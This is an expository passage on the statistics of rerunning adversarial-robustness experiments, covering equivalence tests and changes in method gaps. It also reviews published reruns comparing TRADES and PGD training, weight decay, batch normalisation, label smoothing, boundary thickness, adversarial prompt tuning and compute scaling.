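Under one test, an improvement is meaningful if the better method wins at least 75% of comparisons between single runs. If both methods have normally distributed results with the same spread, that requires an average lead of about 0.95 standard deviations. At a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a lead of 0.19 points would be enough. The test helps judge whether a ranking is repeatable, but a researcher must still decide how many points matter in practice.

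### Showing that a result is unchanged

If a researcher doubles the number of epochs and finds no statistically significant change in a method's robust accuracy, the accuracy may still have changed. With few seeds or noisy training, the confidence interval for the change may include both zero and changes large enough to matter.

An equivalence test addresses this. The researcher first chooses a margin, say one point, that separates negligible changes from important ones. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall of more than one point, each at the 5% level. This is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −1 and +1. With five seeds per setting, the 90% interval is about ±0.24 points when the standard deviation is 0.2 and ±0.59 when it is 0.5. The table shows four possible results.

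| Standard deviation | Observed change | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant change? | Equivalent within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.19 to 0.39 | −0.14 to 0.34 | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.11 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.64 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.13 to 1.33 | 0.01 to 1.19 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.77 to 2.23 | 0.91 to 2.09 | Yes | No |

In the second row, the change is real but too small to matter by the chosen standard. In the third, the data don't show whether anything important changed, so the researcher needs more seeds. If a paper reported only "no significant change", readers couldn't tell the first row from the third.

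The equivalence margin must be based on the original claim, not on the rerun's results. If the original paper reported a gain of 1.5 points, a margin of one point would allow two-thirds of that gain to disappear. Half a point might be more suitable, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, five seeds would be too few to establish equivalence within that margin, because the 90% interval would extend 0.59 points in each direction.

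### Testing whether an effect changed

Most reruns are meant to test whether the gap between two methods changes under new settings. A common mistake is to test the gap separately under each setting and compare whether each result is significant. Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 0.5 points and each average comes from five seeds. A gap of 0.9 ± 0.73 points under the original settings is statistically significant, and a gap of 0.5 ± 0.73 under the new ones is not. These results don't show that the advantage disappeared, because the estimated change in the gap is only 0.4 ± 0.95 points.

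The interval is wider because the change depends on four averages:

$$(A_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{new}}) - (A_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{old}}),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two methods' average robust accuracies. Each average adds its own seed noise, so the variance is twice that of a single gap. With five seeds per average, the 95% interval is ±0.38 points at a standard deviation of 0.2 and ±0.95 at 0.5. Narrowing the ±0.95 to the ±0.73 of a single gap takes eight seeds per average. That is 32 runs in total, compared with ten for the single gap.

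If a method's lead falls by half, detecting that drop takes about 16 times as many runs as detecting the original lead with the same reliability. The drop is half as large as the original lead, and its estimate is noisier.

Showing that the gap stayed the same also takes many runs. Suppose the true gap doesn't change, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the margin is one point. With five seeds per average, the equivalence test has only about a 40% chance of confirming that the gap stayed the same. With ten seeds per average (40 runs in total), the chance rises to about 85%.

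Testing every cell of a large grid for a change would probably produce false alarms. With 27 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 75% even if nothing changed. A researcher with a limited budget can instead choose one or two important combinations in advance, run ten or more seeds on each, and use single runs elsewhere to look for unexpected results.

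## Published reruns that confirmed, changed or reversed a result

Since 2019, reruns that changed the training settings but introduced no new method have twice changed whether TRADES or plain PGD training appears better.

### TRADES and plain adversarial training

For each image, TRADES minimises

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the network's predicted class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ is the weight on stability.

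The main evidence for the TRADES objective was its published robust error of 43.4%, which Rice and colleagues matched by stopping plain adversarial training early. Against the 20-step PGD attack from the TRADES paper, their best checkpoint from plain adversarial training had a robust error of 42.3%, and the best from their own TRADES run had 44.1%. A slightly stronger version of the attack raised both errors by 0.9 points.

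However, the two methods still had different settings. Weight decay was 0.0005 for plain training and 0.0002 for TRADES. The methods also differed in how they chose the attack's starting point and handled batch normalisation during the attack.

Pang and colleagues then trained both methods at the same weight decay. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 8/255. AutoAttack accuracies are in percent, and the last three columns give the TRADES result minus the plain training result, in percentage points.

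| Network | λ | Plain, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack | Difference, AutoAttack | Difference, PGD-10 | Difference, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 | +2.22 | +2.52 | −1.64 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 | +1.64 | +0.81 | −2.03 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 49.03 | 51.18 | +2.15 | +2.47 | −2.23 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 53.26 | 54.22 | +0.96 | −0.17 | −1.10 |
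| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | 48.51 | 48.96 | +0.45 | +0.02 | −2.29 |

At equal weight decay, TRADES has the higher AutoAttack accuracy in every row. The ranking reverses when each method uses its customary weight decay. On WRN-34-10, plain training at 0.0005 beats TRADES at 0.0002 by 1.25 points under AutoAttack and by 2.0 points under PGD-10. The PGD-10 gap is close to the 1.8-point lead that Rice and colleagues found with PGD, so the difference in weight decay could account for that entire lead.

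The size of the TRADES advantage is less certain than its direction. The average lead over the two wide networks falls from 2.2 points at the smaller λ to 1.3 at the larger. These are single runs, but Pang and colleagues also trained one TRADES setting with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Even if the true standard deviation were 0.2 points for every setting, the 0.9-point fall would be about three standard errors. The 0.45-point lead on ResNet-18 could more easily be chance.

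TRADES also has lower clean accuracy in every row, by one to two points. Changing $\beta$ would trade some robust accuracy for clean accuracy, so TRADES's lead might be smaller at equal clean accuracy. The table also doesn't show which method is more robust when each uses its own best weight decay. Plain training gained more than TRADES from the increase to 0.0005, and Ghiasi and colleagues found that 0.00089 was best for plain training in a similar network. Testing both methods at 0.001 and 0.002 would show whether the lead keeps shrinking.

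### A comparison of optimisers with the same weakness

Pang and colleagues also compared optimisers for plain training. On WRN-34-10, SGD with momentum reached 52.19% AutoAttack accuracy, Adam 46.52% and AdamW 45.79%. The order was the same on ResNet-18. They concluded that Adam and AdamW perform worse with a stepwise learning-rate schedule.

They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for Adam and AdamW and mention no change to their default λ of 0.0005. At those values, weight decay shrinks the weights by only 0.000005% per AdamW step, or about 0.2% over the 100 epochs before the first learning-rate drop, so AdamW trained with almost no weight decay. SGD's shrinkage per step was 1,000 times as large, even before counting momentum.

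Weak decay lowered SGD's score by 5.8 points in the sweep of λ, so it could explain much of AdamW's 6.4-point deficit. The experiment still shows that replacing SGD with AdamW is harmful if λ stays the same. Comparing the optimisers themselves would require a rerun that tuned both λ and the learning rate for AdamW.

### Gains that depend on the network or the attack

In 2020, Xie and colleagues reported that smooth activation functions improve robustness on ImageNet. Pang and colleagues tested the claim on CIFAR-10 with weight decay fixed at 0.0005. They trained with TRADES and replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with Softplus, a smooth version of it. AutoAttack accuracy rose by about 1.4 points on ResNet-18 and 0.1 points on WRN-34-10, but fell by 0.2 points on WRN-34-20.

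With plain training, the two wide networks gained 0.5 and 0.4 points. Pang and colleagues inferred that smooth activations help more when a network has too little capacity for adversarial training. This fits their results, but the small network differs from the wide ones in depth as well as width. The rerun supports using Softplus in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but gives little reason to expect a gain in a much larger network.

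The batch normalisation mode used when creating attacked images for training had a more consistent effect. Batch normalisation can use the mean and spread of the current batch (training mode) or averages recorded earlier (evaluation mode). In training mode, every step of the attack also updates the recorded averages, which the network uses at test time. Pang and colleagues suspected that the partly attacked images from these steps blur the averages.

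Switching to evaluation mode, with nothing else changed, raised clean accuracy in all six architectures tested, by 0.9 to 1.9 points, while AutoAttack accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.2 points. The clean gain also appeared with TRADES, at both values of λ. One exception was a WRN-34-10 with Softplus and mild label smoothing, where clean accuracy stayed about the same and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Because the clean gain recurred across so many settings, it is better supported than most one-point differences.

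This choice also affects the TRADES comparison, because the TRADES code used evaluation mode. With that mode and its usual λ, TRADES scored 51.54% on WRN-34-10, which cuts plain training's apparent lead from 1.25 to 0.65 points. On WRN-34-20, the same change widens the lead from 2.1 to 2.7 points.

The estimated gain from label smoothing depends on the attack. Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of smoothing and tested each in several ways. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no smoothing. The 1,000-step attacks used ten restarts.

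| Test attack | Smoothing of 0.2 | Smoothing of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, cross-entropy | +0.64 | +0.55 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, cross-entropy | +0.61 | +0.65 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, C&W loss | +0.35 | −0.11 |
| AutoAttack | +0.69 | +0.32 |
| SPSA | +0.24 | −0.16 |

Smoothing of 0.4 gained 0.65 points under a cross-entropy attack, but the gain disappeared when the same networks were attacked with the C&W loss. Seed noise can't explain the difference, since both attacks tested the same trained weights. Running the cross-entropy attack for more steps didn't reveal the problem. Smoothing of 0.2 helped under all five attacks, but by less than 0.7 points in a single run, so the benefit still needs to be confirmed with more seeds.

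### Boundary thickness under a second training schedule

Some reruns test a trend across many networks instead of a ranking. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, claimed that networks with thicker decision boundaries are more robust. Their measure starts with a training image $x_r$ and an attacked version $x_s$ that the attack pushes towards another class. Along the line between the two images, let $g$ be the probability of the original class minus the probability of the other class. The thickness is

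$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r-x_s\|\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{0<g(x(t))<0.75\}\,dt\right],$$

where $x(t)$ moves along the line as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The integral is the share of the line on which the network leans towards the original class without being very confident. Multiplying by the line's length turns this share into a distance. Yang and colleagues estimated it from 128 points on each line and averaged over 320 images.

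The study trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255, and varied the learning rate, weight decay, an L1 penalty, cutout and the stopping epoch. Most runs lasted 400 epochs, with no drop in the learning rate. As boundary thickness increased, robust test accuracy rose and the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images shrank.

That schedule was unusual, and 400 epochs leave plenty of time for robust overfitting. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 120 epochs and a tenfold drop in the learning rate at epoch 100. They tested weight decays of 0, 0.0001 and 0.0005, along with three learning rates, three L1 penalties and three sizes of cutout. Robustness still rose with thickness. They had also measured thickness with an upper limit of 0.5 instead of 0.75, and with smaller attacks, and found the same trend.

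The rerun shows that the trend doesn't depend on the long schedule. Because it changed training length and the learning-rate schedule together, it can't show how either one affects thickness. It also left out two kinds of network that might break the trend:

- Yang and colleagues kept only settings that gave at least 90% clean accuracy on the training images. This excluded underfitted networks, which could have thick boundaries and poor robustness.
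- They tested no weight decay above 0.0005. Larger values can eventually lower robust accuracy, as earlier sweeps found, while perhaps continuing to thicken the boundary.

Weight decay can also change thickness without changing robustness. For a linear classifier with two classes and weights $w$, the formula simplifies to

$$\Theta = \frac{\ln 7}{\|w\|} \approx \frac{1.95}{\|w\|},$$

provided that the line is long enough. Halving the weights and the bias doubles the thickness but leaves the decision boundary in the same place, so an attacker needs exactly the same perturbation as before. In deep networks, thickness also depends on the scale of the logits, so a sweep of λ could change it without any change in robustness. Repeating the measurement after adjusting every network to the same average confidence would test this.

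Thickness and robustness may also move in opposite directions during training. Yang and colleagues saw thickness fall when the learning rate dropped in standard training, while robust accuracy usually jumps after such a drop in adversarial training. Although these observations come from different kinds of training, they are a reason to compare networks only at the same stage of the schedule.

Yang and colleagues also tried to thicken the boundary. They modified mixup so that, about half the time, it blended an image with random noise, which they labeled as an eleventh class. For both versions of mixup, they tried three learning rates, ran each three times and reported the results from the best rate. Accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 2.0% with ordinary mixup to 11.7% with the modified version. When they added the noise class but never blended noise with images, accuracy was 4.4%,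 so the blending accounts for most of the gain.

Blending noise into the training data raised both thickness and robustness, which is better evidence than the correlation. But the noise changes the data in many ways, so thickness may not be the reason it helped. Weight decay stayed at 0.0001 throughout.

### Prompt tuning for vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts, for example "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with a few adjustable vectors and trains only those. Adversarial prompt tuning, or APT, trains these vectors on attacked images.

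In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that this training can harm robustness on classes it doesn't include. As training continued on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the loss on attacked images fell or stayed stable for the training classes but rose for new classes. For the new classes, the gap between the losses on attacked and clean images also widened. This differs from ordinary robust overfitting, which appears on new images of the same classes.

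Chen and colleagues repeated APT with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and training lengths from 50 to 200 epochs to check whether one training recipe had caused the gap between training classes and new classes. The gap appeared throughout, but its size varied. The rerun therefore supports the claim that the gap exists over this range, but not any particular figure for its size. It didn't vary weight decay.

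It also leaves open how much of the benefit of the new method, ADAPT, would remain in shorter runs. ADAPT trains a second set of prompts to pick up features that work only for the training classes, and pushes the main prompt away from them. The table shows percentages averaged over 11 datasets at a radius of 4/255. The first row is the original robust CLIP model with hand-written prompts.

| Method | Training classes: clean | Training classes: robust | New classes: clean | New classes: robust |
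|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt tuning | 44.51 | 14.62 | 42.16 | 16.14 |
| APT | 58.62 | 27.40 | 30.13 | 10.96 |
| ADAPT | 60.04 | 27.48 | 38.98 | 15.65 |

ADAPT's robust accuracy on new classes is 4.7 points higher than APT's. Much of this gain comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy rises from 5.33% to 26.56%. Without EuroSAT, the average gain is about 3.0 points. The untuned model is still slightly more robust than ADAPT on new classes, including under AutoAttack.

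On most of these datasets, both APT and ADAPT trained for 200 epochs. If APT loses robustness on new classes as training continues, stopping it earlier might recover some of the 4.7 points, perhaps with worse results on the training classes. The learning-rate and epoch rerun reports the loss gap only for APT, so it can't show whether earlier stopping would help. A fair test would compare both methods at several stopping points and choose among them using validation classes that appear in neither training nor testing. Rice and colleagues applied a similar test to TRADES.

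The paper's second comparison uses shorter runs of 10 epochs. It compares FAP, an earlier method that also adjusts prompts inside the image encoder, with a version of ADAPT that uses the same kind of prompts. ADAPT's gain on new classes was only 1.6 points. On EuroSAT, FAP scored higher, with 28.00% to ADAPT's 20.05%. The gain may be smaller because of the shorter training or the different prompts, since both changed.

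### Compressible networks across datasets, attacks and architectures

Barsbey and colleagues claimed more broadly that networks become easier to attack when a few neurons or directions dominate their layers. Such networks are called compressible because removing their weaker parts reduces accuracy only slightly.

The argument depends on two measures of a layer's weight matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. A matrix's singular values are its stretching factors in different directions. The spectral norm is a tenth of the Frobenius norm if the matrix has 100 equal nonzero singular values, and the two norms are equal if only one singular value is nonzero. Concentrating the weight in one direction can therefore make the layer ten times as sensitive to a perturbation in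 that direction, even if the Frobenius norm stays the same.

Barsbey and colleagues tested the prediction with several penalties and restrictions that make networks more compressible. They used fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks on datasets from MNIST to ImageNet, with and without adversarial training. On a ResNet-18, the pattern of results stayed the same under four alternative attacks, including AutoAttack and the gradient-free Square Attack.

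The table shows results from two of these replications, in percent. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned transformers pretrained on ImageNet, adding a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer neurons. They used CIFAR-10 for ViT and SVHN for Swin, a transformer that processes images in small windows.

| Penalty strength | ViT: clean | ViT: robust | Swin: clean | Swin: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
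| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.001 | 92.6 | 36.2 | 87.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

Swin's robust accuracy fell by 30 points while its clean accuracy fell by only 1.4, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the lost robustness. ViT lost robustness sooner, but part of that loss coincided with a 9-point drop in clean accuracy.

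Weight decay and training length received much less attention than the architecture and the attack. The default was AdamW with $\lambda = 0.01$, and standard training stopped when the validation loss had not improved for 10 epochs. The replications did not vary $\lambda$ or this rule. A stronger penalty might make training stop earlier or later, and the comparison would then mix the effects of compressibility and training length. Reporting the stopping epoch for each penalty strength would show whether this happened.

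A sweep of weight decay would be especially useful, because the theory bounds a layer's sensitivity by the product of a compressibility term and the layer's Frobenius norm. Stronger decay could reduce the norm and offset some of the harm from compressibility. Barsbey and colleagues controlled for this in their fully connected networks by holding the Frobenius norm fixed after every update. The harm remained, so overall weight size can't explain it there. In ResNet-18 they used ordinary weight decay instead and still saw the effect, but at only one value of λ.

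One experiment varied the learning rate. Raising it improved robust accuracy at first, but the benefit disappeared once the network became more compressible. Under AdamW, a higher learning rate also speeds up weight decay. If the weight decay coefficient λ stayed at its default, either the larger gradient steps or the faster decay could have affected robustness.

Compressing the networks can also reverse their ranking. Before pruning (removing less important parts), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without the penalty was more robust than one with it. After heavy pruning, the network with the penalty kept much more of its clean and robust accuracy than the other did. No pruned network beat the original unpruned one, so the results still support a conflict between compression and robustness. But someone who must prune heavily should compare the networks after pruning.

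### A large sweep and results that were hard to reproduce

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. They varied six choices:

- plain PGD training or TRADES;
- four sizes of wide residual network;
- two activation functions;
- training attacks of 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 steps;
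- 100 epochs, or 400 epochs with weight averaging;
- CIFAR-10 alone, or with a million generated images added.

A full grid of these options needs $2\times4\times2\times5\times2\times2 = 320$ runs and can show whether the effect of one choice depends on another. Without generated images, the longer schedule with averaging and the choice between plain training and TRADES both made a considerable difference to AutoAttack accuracy. With generated images, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more. A ranking of TRADES and plain training on CIFAR-10 alone may therefore be a poor guide to recipes that use generated data.

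Despite its size, the grid can't isolate the effect of training length. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a running average of the network's weights (weight averaging) in every 400-epoch run but in none of the 100-epoch runs, because they judged 100 epochs too short for averaging to help. Any difference between the two schedules could come from the extra epochs, the averaging or both. They did not vary weight decay.

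They also estimated how robust accuracy grows with computation. They divided the runs into groups by training cost, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each group and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{computation})^{0.01}.$$

With this exponent, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise 60% to only 61.4%. They concluded that more computation alone is an inefficient way to improve robustness.

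The conclusion holds for the recipes in the grid, where extra computation went into larger networks, more attack steps or the longer schedule, with at most one million generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues later reached 73.71% with far more images. Their result doesn't contradict the fitted curve, but it shows that the curve poorly predicts what computation can achieve when the amount of data also grows.

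Debenedetti and colleagues also found that some of the best-performing published methods were difficult to reproduce exactly. They took this as a sign that the methods are sensitive to minor changes in the training setup. That is a reasonable suspicion, but a failed reproduction can have other causes. The original run may have been unusually good, its description may have left out a necessary detail, or the new code may contain a mistake.

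The TRADES reruns by Pang and colleagues contain a similar discrepancy. The network that Zhang and colleagues released has an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.08% at a radius of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255. When Pang and colleagues trained the same architecture with the original weight decay and evaluation-mode batch normalisation, they got 51.85%. The standard deviation across five seeds at $\lambda = 0.0005$ was 0.24 points at this radius, so seed noise is unlikely to explain the 1.2-point shortfall.

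The discrepancy affects the estimated gain from the stronger weight decay. The five seeds averaged 54.28%, which is 2.4 points above the rerun with the original λ but only 1.2 points above the released network. The 2.4-point difference is the better estimate of the effect of λ, because both results came from the same research team and code. The improvement over the network that other researchers could already download was 1.2 points.

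Training length might explain the shortfall. Pang and colleagues describe their best TRADES network as differing from the original only in weight decay, but their default schedule lasts 110 epochs, while the published TRADES code stops after 76. Testing both schedules with both weight decay values would take 20 runs, with five seeds per combination. These runs would show whether the shorter schedule recovers the missing 1.2 points, and whether stronger weight decay helps as much when training stops at epoch 76.
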